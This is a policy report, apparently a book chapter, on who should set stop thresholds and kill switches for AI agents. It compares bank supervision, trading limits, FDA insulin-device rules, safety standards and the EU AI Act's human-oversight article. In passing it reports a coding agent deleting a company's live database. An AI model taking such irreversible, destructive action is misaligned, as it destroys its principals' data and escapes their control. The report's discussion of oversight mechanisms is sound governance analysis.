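In routine examinations, the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking banks where they use AI in higher-risk work, how people oversee it and whether they have controls such as "kill switches". *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Financial Express, attributes this account to three unnamed sources. In June, the regulators were still gathering information about banks' practices and were not yet giving them instructions.

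State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella organisation has published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

In November the OCC went further, with a framework for examiners that does cover agents. The framework is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) because the OCC, following an executive order, now uses that term for artificial intelligence. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. By this reasoning, the invoice agent deserves closer attention than a far more capable chatbot.

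The OCC's framework leaves the threshold to the bank. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may document when an agent needs human review or suspension, and may adjust its thresholds to the consequences and the agent's autonomy. The law firm adds that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The framework does suggest monitoring not only average performance but also rare events that could cause serious harm, which the old emphasis on a model's accuracy could easily miss.

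Questions like these are useful only if examiners ask for a demonstration. If an examiner had asked Knight in July 2012 whether the account had a limit, Knight could truthfully have said yes. A test order above the limit would have quickly exposed the problem. For an agent, an examiner could ask the firm to show that a test payment above the cap fails, and then ask who can raise the cap and when someone last did.

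### Accountability and the human in the loop

In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, doubt that having a person approve an agent's actions is the right safeguard. They consider overall accountability more important.

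Evidence from other settings supports their doubt about human approval. The testers in Anthropic's trial refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Citigroup's trader, also a human in the loop, dismissed 711 warnings. Human approval also does not exempt a trading firm from the rules, because ESMA still counts an order as algorithmic if a computer chose its price or size and a trader then authorised it. An accountable manager, by contrast, has a reason to find out whether the reviewers are catching anything, and can replace them with a better check if they are not.

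One objection is that accountability comes after the harm, and penalties cannot undo trades. The SEC fined Knight $12 million more than fourteen months after the losses, by which time Knight had merged with a competitor. Citigroup's fines took two years.

Managers often behave better when they expect to be blamed, as defenders of accountability would point out, but Knight fits that argument poorly. Its managers already had a motive to prevent the loss, because the firm stood to lose far more from its own error than from any fine, yet it still left its limit unconnected. They didn't know that the limit would fail, and a heavier penalty would have helped only if it had led somebody to test the limit.

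Britain makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a financial firm's business, but Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that AI has exposed a gap in this system. He finds that the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, contains little about what regulators expect. If managers can't tell what a reasonable threshold looks like, the threat of blame may leave them unable to decide or lead them to collect excessive approvals.

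Officials can have both accountability and a mechanism that stops the agent. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called in September for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). The invoice firm could sensibly combine a hard block that works without anyone's attention with a named manager who signs off on the threshold and has watched the block reject a test payment. Staff could then review only the few invoices that a phone call to the supplier would settle.

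### What an invoice agent can borrow from trading

Finance gives good reason to let the deploying firm choose its own limit, provided that the law or a regulator sets the conditions the limit must meet. The two failures most strongly support requiring that the limit stop the action, apply to the total, and be impossible for the person who wants the work finished to change. Most trading controls have a simple equivalent for the invoice agent.

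| Trading control | Equivalent for the invoice agent | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Hold any invoice more than 10% above the order | A forged invoice for the right amount |
| Maximum order value | Hold any payment above $10,000 | A forged invoice for $9,000 |
| Throttle | Halt after 150 payments in a day until the finance director restarts the agent | A single forged payment |
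| Kill functionality | Cancel all payments that are waiting to go out | Payments that the bank has already made |

These controls would put little burden on the firm. With 1,000 invoices a month, it pays about 50 on a working day, so a limit of 150 payments a day would rarely interfere with legitimate work. The limit would contain an agent that had started paying every invoice repeatedly, but it would do almost nothing about the five forged invoices a month, because the agent pays those at its normal pace.

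The last column shows the main weakness of the analogy. A trading firm knows an order's exact size before sending it and can check it against a current market price. The errors at Knight and Citigroup were also far out of proportion to normal business. But someone forging an invoice chooses an amount that looks ordinary. Measuring that amount more accurately won't help, because the risk lies in who receives the money.

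Other agents have even less to measure. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, it used a short command that affected one storage volume. A cap on the number of deleted volumes would not have stopped it, because the harm came from losing the live data on that volume. An email has no size that corresponds to the harm it might do. Finance offers a well-developed way to govern a number once a firm has found something worth measuring, but not a way to find it.

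Trading firms also have separate risk and compliance departments, which regulators can require them to use. In a mid-sized firm, the same finance director may choose the cap, supervise the clerks and answer for late payments. The firm could ask its outside accountant to approve any increase, or place the cap with its bank and require two signatures to change it. This would provide less independence than a bank has, but would be much better than letting one busy person change the cap alone.

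The incentives also differ, because Knight bore most of its loss itself. Rules that rely on the firm's own risk tolerance are safer for a trading desk than for an agent that handles other people's medical records.

Even a firm with the right incentives can monitor only its own agent. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, examined in November what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information. If a hundred funds each let an agent sell up to $50 million when prices fall, they can together sell $5 billion into a falling market without any fund exceeding its limit. No fund could prevent this by tightening its own threshold, because the other 99 would still sell.

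## Sector regulators as setters: the example of medical devices

A regulator with authority over all hundred funds could limit their combined sales, which no single fund can do. Regulators can also act for people who bear a risk without choosing it. A hospital patient didn't pick the infusion pump, can't test its software and will probably never learn what dose limit the maker set. The maker and the hospital count only the part of the harm that reaches them through lawsuits and lost business.

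A regulator can also require evidence before anyone uses a product, whereas a court has to wait until somebody is hurt. This protects careful companies too. If one pump maker pays for a clinical trial and its competitor doesn't, the careful maker has higher costs and a product that looks the same. If the law requires a trial from both, the careful maker is no longer at a disadvantage.

Medical devices are a good test of these advantages because some already change a drug dose every few minutes without human approval. For automated insulin delivery, the FDA's records show who chose many of the numbers.

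### Insulin and the cost of stopping

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients have to take it. Too much insulin can push glucose so low that the patient has a seizure or passes out, while too little lets glucose rise, which damages organs over the years and can quickly cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors generally aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

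If an invoice agent halts, a supplier waits for its money, but a patient whose insulin pump stops for long enough ends up in hospital. An insulin system therefore can't just switch off, and whoever sets its stop threshold must also decide what the device does when it reaches that threshold.

The FDA set minimum accuracy figures for the system's glucose sensor. The manufacturer proposes limits for the controller (the dosing algorithm), and the FDA judges whether they are good enough. The patient or clinician can then adjust a target within the range the FDA cleared.

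### Fixed numbers for the sensor

The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) contains the sensor rule, section 862.1355 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The maker must run a clinical study comparing sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. For adults, the results must meet the following minimums.

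| Sensor reading | Close to the blood value | Not wildly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

Across the whole range, over 87% of readings must be within 20% of the blood value. A maker can't easily pass by luck, because each percentage applies to the lower end of a confidence interval (a one-sided 95% bound), not the observed result. To pass the 87% test, a study with 100 independent readings would need about 93% of them to be within 20% of the blood value, while a study with 1,000 would need only about 89%.

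The rule is strictest about errors that would make the controller do the opposite of what the patient needs. If the sensor showed 200 mg/dL when blood glucose was 60, the controller would give more insulin to someone whose glucose was already dangerously low. The rule therefore allows no reading above 180 when blood glucose is below 70, and no reading below 70 when it is above 180. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is actually falling by more than 2, or the reverse.

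One drawback of the absolute ban is that makers who collect more data are more likely to break it. If such an error occurs once in 20,000 readings, a study with 2,000 readings has about a 10% chance of failing, and one with 10,000 has about a 39% chance.

These figures determine how much margin a stop threshold needs, though none of them is itself a stop threshold. A controller that recalculates every five minutes uses 288 readings a day, and with a sensor that only just met the 87% floor, about 37 of them could be more than 20% off. A pump that suspends insulin at a reading of 70 would keep delivering insulin if the patient's blood glucose were 60 but the sensor read 72. The maker could allow for this error by setting the pump to suspend at 80, but the patient would then have more needless stops.

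The FDA set these requirements when it ruled on a request from one company, Dexcom, for its G6 sensor. It received the request in December 2017 and ruled 109 days later. The FDA doesn't explain in the published order why it set the floor at 87% and not 85% or 90%, so the figures may reflect what the first sensor could achieve as much as what patients need. It is sensible to start with a floor that at least one maker has met, but the FDA would have to raise it as sensors improve.

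The FDA gives a lighter review to sensors that meet the minimum figures. A sensor that falls short isn't banned, but it goes into the highest-risk class of devices and needs the agency's most demanding approval.

### Limits that the maker proposes

Section 862.1356, the rule for the controller, gives no figure for how much insulin a controller may deliver or when it must stop. Instead, the requirements in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) use the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA" ten times. The phrase applies to the clinical data, the training plan, the specifications for connected sensors and pumps, and the measures that keep treatment safe when a connection drops.

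Leaving the numbers out makes sense because a dose limit that is safe with one algorithm may be dangerous with another that predicts glucose differently, whereas the FDA can compare any two sensors with the same blood sample. But without numbers, a maker can't be sure in advance what will pass. RAPS's *When FDA can accept greater premarket uncertainty* reports that when the FDA was writing separate guidance on uncertainty, the trade group AdvaMed objected to the word "appropriate" as subjective. The FDA then used the word less often in that guidance.

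Some of the requirements for the controller would suit other agents. The controller must record its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Its maker must also plan how to divide responsibility for complaints, injury reports and investigations with the makers of the connected devices. The companies involved in the PocketOS deletion had no comparable arrangement.

### How two insulin devices stop

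Omnipod 5, an insulin system made by Insulet, limits automated dosing when its sensor data gets too old. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for its controller, the system normally recalculates the dose every five minutes. If it receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it enters a limited mode that delivers no more than the background insulin already programmed. It returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives.

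For this stop, the controller only has to detect that data are missing. It doesn't have to estimate its own chance of error, which language models do badly. Waiting twenty minutes carries some risk, because glucose falling by 2 mg/dL a minute would drop from 110 to 70 in that time. But a shorter limit would interrupt treatment whenever the signal briefly dropped out.

The stopping threshold on Medtronic's MiniMed 530G, an insulin pump the FDA approved in 2013, is a glucose level. The user sets it between 60 and 90 mg/dL, and when the sensor reading reaches it, the pump sounds an alarm and suspends insulin. If nobody responds, delivery resumes after two hours. A falsely low reading can cause a needless stop, but the time limit keeps it from lasting all night.

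An invoice agent could have a similar fallback mode. If the supplier database stopped responding, the agent could keep paying rent and electricity bills to accounts that hadn't changed and hold all other payments. That would do less damage than a complete halt, and staff would have less reason to bypass the stop.

### The range left to the patient

Omnipod 5 users can choose a glucose target between 110 and 150 mg/dL. Tandem's competing Control-IQ controller aims for 112.5 to 160 mg/dL, and users can't change that range, according to the manufacturer's comparison reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics. The FDA cleared two similar products that give the patient different amounts of control.

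Insulet tested several glucose targets in an early study of 36 people. Among the children, the median share of time with glucose below 70 mg/dL was 0.9% at a target of 110 and 0.5% at 150. The average share of time above 180 was 27.1% at the lower target and 45.9% at the higher one. A child who moved to the higher target could expect roughly six minutes less a day with low glucose and four and a half hours more with high glucose. These figures are rough, because only 11 children used the lower target and 18 the higher, for a few days each, but a family and its doctor can still use them to choose a target.

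Letting the patient choose makes sense because the patient suffers from errors in both directions. The invoice firm, by contrast, can loosen its cap and leave suppliers or customers with part of the loss. The limits of the range still matter, because a patient frightened of high glucose might otherwise pick a target of 80.

Insulet's main trial followed 240 people at 17 sites for 13 weeks. Children's glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 68.0% of the time, up from 52.5% during two weeks of their usual treatment. For participants aged 14 to 70, the share rose from 64.7% to 73.9%. Three people had severe low glucose, which the investigators did not attribute to the device, and one had ketoacidosis that was possibly related to it.

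The trial had no comparison group, so extra attention from the researchers may explain part of the improvement. It was also too small to rule out rare harms. The participants used the system for a combined total of about 60 years, so even if none of them had suffered a particular injury, its true rate could have been as high as one per 20 years of use. For this reason, the controller rule lets the FDA require data collection after sale.

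### The 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices

Insulin systems are one kind of closed-loop device, which measures something in the body and adjusts treatment in response. Others control anaesthesia, blood pressure or the oxygen from a ventilator. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives makers non-binding advice on designing and testing these devices. It relies heavily on two international standards, ISO 14971 and IEC 60601-1-10, which the next chapter discusses.

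The guidance gives as much weight to starting and ending automation as to the automation itself. Entrance criteria are the information about the patient, the device and its surroundings that the device needs before starting an automated mode. Exit criteria are the information it must give the user when that mode ends, such as the patient's condition and how much drug it has delivered. When the device stops because of a fault, it enters its fallback mode.

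Agents often lack an equivalent of the exit criteria. Suppose the invoice agent halts halfway through a batch and reports only "task stopped". The clerk doesn't know which suppliers the agent has paid and may pay some twice. A useful exit message would list the completed payments, the pending ones and the reason for the halt.

The FDA also asks makers to consider who will operate the device and whether patients can change its target. Being able to change the target is useful only if the maker discloses the adjustable range and what the device does at each end.

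The guidance warns that automation can cause complacency, where users watch a machine less carefully because it seems reliable, and skill degradation, where they lose the ability to make a decision that the machine usually makes. Both make a stop less useful. A patient whose controller has worked for three years may not remember how to calculate a dose when it hands over control, and a clerk who has seen only the agent's summaries may not know how to check a bank account. A setter who plans to rely on people after a stop should therefore have them practise the task.

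The guidance recommends that manufacturers watch for changes to components supplied by other companies and check whether the device still meets its specifications, but it gives no specific advice on machine learning.

### Changing the software without a new application

A maker that improves the algorithm in an approved device may need to apply again. A predetermined change control plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can later introduce those changes without a new submission.

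For example, a plan might let a maker retrain a controller's glucose predictions as long as simulated patients spend no more time below 70 mg/dL than before. Lowering the bottom of the target range from 110 to 90 would fall outside the plan and require a new application. The regulator approves the limits and tests once, and the maker can then update the controller within them at its own speed.

The FDA authorised such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans work only for changes the maker can foresee. A company that builds a device on another firm's language model may not know when the next version will arrive or how its behaviour will differ.

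A deploying firm could use the same idea for its own thresholds. Its finance director might agree in advance to raise the invoice cap from $10,000 to $12,000 if a reviewer finds no forgeries in the last 500 payments between those amounts. Any larger increase would need a new decision.

### Why a regulator may choose badly

Regulators are often slow. The FDA took 400 days to clear the first Omnipod 5 controller, according to 510k Database's *K203774 SmartAdjust technology*, although that may include time the maker spent answering questions. A later version took 67 days, according to 510k Database's *K241777*. If that pattern is typical, most of the delay comes with the first product of its kind, and AI agents are now at that stage. A developer might replace the model behind an agent several times in 400 days.

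Delay also harms people. The children in Insulet's trial gained about 3.7 hours a day in the healthy glucose range. A child who would have benefited as much goes without those hours while the review lasts, unless another product is available, as Tandem's was for some patients. Nobody reports this loss as an injury, but officials will hear about an overdose from a pump they approved, so they have a reason to ask for one more study. In the earlier example, an authority that counted the whole loss from failing to stop but only a tenth of the cost of stopping preferred a threshold ten times too strict.

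Another weakness is that the FDA knows far less about commercial language models than the companies that build them. It has long experience with glucose, but it can't inspect the inside of these models. In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Kayla Cristales predicts that the agency may end up relying heavily on companies to report how their devices change.

That dependence can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because an official who hears from manufacturers every week and from patients twice a year will understand the manufacturers' problems better. Politics can add pressure in the same direction. The FDA, for example, linked its recent work on generative AI to the Trump administration's priority of getting medical products to market faster. Capture makes a regulator too lax, but fear of blame makes it too strict, so we can't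 predict from the incentives alone which way a given threshold will be wrong.

A regulator's mistake also affects every firm it regulates. A firm that chooses a bad cap can learn from any competitors that choose better ones, but if the FDA sets a bad cap, every maker must use it until the rule changes. The FDA's most demanding form of approval may also block the lawsuits that would have exposed the error.

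### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about medical devices that use generative AI. The agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the FDA has legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

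The FDA's discussion paper ranks what a device does by its autonomy and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) divides autonomy into four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice on treating poison ivy ranks low, while advice on changing an insulin dose ranks high even though the software only gives information. Among devices that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

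The FDA would count both missed and unnecessary escalations as errors, so a device that sends every patient to the emergency department would score badly. This is better than a test that counts only missed stops, which a maker could pass with a device that always stops.

In the paper's separate discussion of agents, the FDA asks whether they need extra evaluation or oversight because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. A proposed test would check whether agents notice errors in their tools and wait for a person before taking an irreversible action. The paper doesn't propose a separate framework for agents or a level of risk at which they must stop.

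The FDA also considers how well a device must perform. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), one option is to compare the device with a median clinician doing the same task. The regulator would then have a standard without having to invent a number. But a device can match a clinician's average performance and still make rare errors that no clinician would make, so the comparison would have to include the worst mistakes.

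### More uncertainty before sale, more monitoring after

The most disputed idea in the paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists some monitoring options, including repeating the original tests, having clinicians review a sample of cases and watching for declining performance.

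Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study done before sale tests one version of a product in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. A simple calculation partly supports this argument. Suppose a controller gives a dangerous dose once in every 50,000 days of use, on average. A trial like Insulet's, which covers about 22,000 days, would miss the fault about two times in three. With 100,000 users, the fault would occur about twice a day, so monitoring should soon reveal it. But dozens of patients might be harmed in the first month.

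The FDA could reduce that harm by limiting early sales. With 5,000 users, the same fault would appear about once every ten days, so the maker could find it after a few cases. The exchange makes sense when failures show up quickly and someone other than the maker can see them. It works badly for harm that takes years to appear, or that doctors would blame on the disease.

The FDA has offered something similar before. Under its earlier guidance on uncertainty, the agency might accept more uncertainty about breakthrough devices, which treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions, if they were subject to controls after sale, according to the National Law Review. Lenz writes that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to do this. We would expect that reluctance from officials who fear blame.

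Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors are responsible for selling products that keep working well, but in her experience they don't always do so. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups also want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their products. That is true of the model, but only the hospital can see how its staff respond to the device, such as whether the night staff have begun to dismiss its alarms.

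### Other objections, and software outside the rules

By November, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Several criticisms concern how to turn a risk grid into an actual threshold. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the FDA's existing device classes. Lenz objects that it doesn't address how a maker should set acceptance criteria for a product whose outputs vary. Without those criteria, the grid can rank devices by risk but can't show whether any of them is safe enough.

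The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) finds no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. The Chamber, a business lobby with an interest in lighter rules, also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design around categories instead of reducing risk. The warning is sound nonetheless. A $10,000 payment cap has the same flaw, because a forger can ask for $9,900. The Chamber proposes requirements that rise gradually with risk, which would reduce the problem but make it harder for a company to know what it must do.

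Formal policy may still be months or years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

A regulator's threshold also applies only to the products it regulates. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians, and exempted more of this software from review. Arnold & Porter explains that the exemption depends on whether the software supports a professional's judgement without replacing it, and whether the professional can check the reasons for its advice. An agent that changes a dose by itself should therefore remain under review. But the exemption relies on clinicians actually checking those reasons, and testers in Anthropic's trial approved most of the dangerous commands, which gives reason to doubt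 that clinicians will.

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has also loosened its limits on which digital tools count as wellness products. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told the outlet that most generative AI health tools stay just outside what is regulated, for example by handling administrative work. Strict rules for devices can therefore push companies towards products that no regulator examines.

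Sources disagree even on whether the FDA has authorised any device with generative AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics counts one, a tool from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two may be using different definitions, because Innolitics describes the tool as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. That design is worth copying however the FDA classifies it, because the language model handles the conversation with the patient but can't change the protocol.

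### Which agents could have a threshold like this

The FDA could set useful limits for insulin systems because it had a measurable quantity, a known harm and trial data that connected the two. A laboratory can check a glucose reading, doctors know what happens below 70 mg/dL, and a trial with a few hundred patients can show how often glucose falls that low when they use a device. Some other uses of agents share these features.

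| Agent's task | Something to measure | Known harm | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a ventilator | Oxygen in the blood | Injury from too little or too much oxygen | Clinical trials |
| Keeping a vaccine store cold | Temperature | Vaccines spoil outside a known range | Tests in an empty store |
| Paying invoices | Amount and changed bank details | Lost money | Past invoices, although forgers change their methods |
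| Changing live software | Nothing that suits every change | Anything from a typing error to a lost database | Test tasks that may not resemble the customer's system |

A regulator could set a numerical threshold for a ventilator or a vaccine store and expect it to remain sensible for years. Live software gives the regulator no quantity to set a threshold on, so it would do better to require a mechanism, such as a delay before any deletion becomes permanent.

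The invoice agent falls in between. A financial regulator couldn't choose one cap for every firm, but it could do roughly what the FDA did for the glucose sensor and set a minimum accuracy for the check. For instance, the check might have to catch at least 90% of a set of test forgeries while holding no more than 2% of genuine invoices. The firm would still choose its own cap. The main difficulty, which glucose sensors don't face, is that forgers would study the test and adapt. The regulator would need new test forgeries every few months, much more often than the FDA revises its rules.

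## Standards bodies as setters: methods, numbers and delay

A regulator that wanted invoice agents to catch 90% of test forgeries would need somebody to write the test. Standards bodies typically do this kind of work, through committees of specialists who agree on technical requirements. ISO covers most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical equipment. In Europe, two linked organisations, CEN and CENELEC, do similar work through the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Companies, consultancies, universities, public authorities and consumer groups send experts to the committees, and the national bodies comment on the drafts.

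A voluntary standard gains force when a contract, court or regulator uses it. A hospital can write one into its contract with a pump maker. A court may treat compliance as evidence of care. The FDA relies on two of the standards below in its advice on closed-loop devices.

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to "harmonised" standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that it requests a standard, the standards bodies write it and the Commission checks the result. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet those requirements. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way.

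### Standards that prescribe a method

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, specifies how a maker should decide whether a risk is acceptable but does not set the acceptable level. The maker lists what could go wrong and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It compares these estimates with its own criteria for acceptable risk, set under a policy from its top management. If a risk is too high, the maker should first change the design, then add protection such as an alarm, and rely on warnings only after that. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

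ISO 14971 requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable level. Suppose one maker of insulin pumps accepts a serious overdose once in a billion automatic doses and its competitor accepts one in 100 million. If each pump doses every five minutes and has 100,000 users, the first maker can expect about 10 serious overdoses a year and the second about 105. Both could have followed the standard correctly. Following it does leave a written record, so a regulator can see that the second maker accepted ten times the risk and ask why.

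IEC 60601-1-10 does the same for closed-loop controllers. The maker must specify and test how the controller behaves, including how far it overshoots its target, how long it takes to settle and what its fallback mode does. The maker chooses the acceptable overshoot, since one figure could hardly suit both a blood pressure drug and an anaesthetic.

### Standards that prescribe a number

Robots that work beside people have much more specific limits. ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, gives maximum forces and pressures for robot contact with different parts of the body. A robot that traps a worker's hand may press with at most 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, while the limit for the face is 65 newtons. For most parts of the body, a brief knock may be twice as hard as a sustained squeeze. In 2025 ISO moved this material into the second part of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for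 industrial robots.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each began to feel pain. The force limits come mainly from a review of earlier research.

An experiment like this shows how many people feel pain at a given pressure, but somebody still has to decide how many is too many. The committee set each pressure limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so about three in four volunteers had begun to feel pain at the limit. The 25th percentile would have fit the data equally well and protected more people, but it would have made robots slower or weaker. The committee's choice is defensible for a factory, because pain begins well before injury. It would be harder to defend for a robot in a care home, since the volunteers were healthy adults.

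IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often they fail dangerously.

| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Function needed more often: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
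| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The standard doesn't assign a level to a particular plant. Suppose pressure in a chemical tank would rise dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate a burst once in 5,000 years. The shut-off valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which makes it SIL 2. The owner or a regulator sets the figure of 5,000 years, so even this very numerical standard leaves them to judge how much harm is acceptable.

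These bands would mislead if applied to agents. The invoice firm receives five forgeries a month, so the right-hand column would apply. If the firm's checks missed one forgery a month, they would fail about once in 730 hours, more than a hundred times too often for SIL 1. Yet the break-even formula might show that catching that last forgery costs more than it saves. A language model's mistakes also fit neither of the standard's categories of failure well. The bands cover random hardware failures, such as a worn valve. IEC 61508 treats software faults as design errors, to be prevented through careful development, because software repeats the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur.

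### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act uses harmonised standards to detail its requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, credit scoring, safety components in critical infrastructure and robot-assisted surgery. The requirements would apply to an agent that rejects job applicants, but probably not to the agent in the running example, because paying invoices isn't among the listed uses.

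Article 14 requires the provider (roughly, the developer) to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deploying firm to carry out. According to VDE, a German technical association, the oversight needed depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

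The deploying firm must assign competent people with enough training and authority to do this. It must also monitor the system and suspend it if risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise. Article 14 doesn't specify how likely a wrongful rejection must be before the recruitment agent passes an application to a person. One might expect the standards to provide that kind of detail.

### Where the European standards stand

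The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI. Those for listed uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

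EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to get legal effect. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates this to 14 October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request. The other standards were still in development that month.

| Document | Subject | Latest stage | What it offers on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In force | Requirements for how a provider runs its processes |
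| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, May 2026 | Providers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, August 2026 | Clauses on reaction time and alerts, but no heading for a risk level |

The risk management draft comes closest to a rule on thresholds. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". That sentence is almost identical to one in ISO 14971, the medical device standard, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". The draft also adopts much of that standard's procedure and its definition of risk as the probability and severity of harm.

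The draft covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It covers damage to property or data only when that damage can affect those, and it is not meant for managing the risks that organisations themselves face. Even if the invoice agent were high-risk, the draft would therefore not cover a forged payment that cost the firm only money. It also would not cover the deletion of a company's database, unless the loss could harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

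The human oversight draft is more specific about how people intervene. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes the time people have to react, overload, automation bias and the move to a safe state. It divides oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. DIN says Germany's public enquiry on the draft closed on 7 October 2026. ISO and IEC are also preparing international guidance on human oversight, which DIN's *Information technology* lists as a draft from November 2025.

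Other parts of the programme also lack numerical thresholds. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the accuracy standard gives metrics and methods but no minimum accuracy that a system must reach to be sold. They add that most providers assess their own compliance, with outside assessment only in limited circumstances. So under the current drafts, the developer of the recruitment agent would choose the acceptable level of risk and usually judge whether the agent meets it. Under EU trading rules, by contrast, the firm that uses the software chooses the limits.

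### Whether people can oversee an agent at all

Gardhouse and colleagues make a more basic objection to Article 14. They argue that it assumes people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Both assumptions are doubtful for an agent that works faster than a person can read, or that directs several other agents. Somebody must specify beforehand what should trigger a kill switch, which is difficult when the agent meets situations nobody foresaw. A rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.

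They also object that the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deploying firm to put complex oversight measures in place, even though the provider must design for oversight and explain the measures to the firm. The provider may also lack information, because it often builds on another company's model and the Act doesn't require that company to disclose much about how the model behaves.

The objection about legibility is strong when oversight depends on understanding the agent. A recruiter who sees only "application rejected" can't tell whether the agent misread a foreign qualification.

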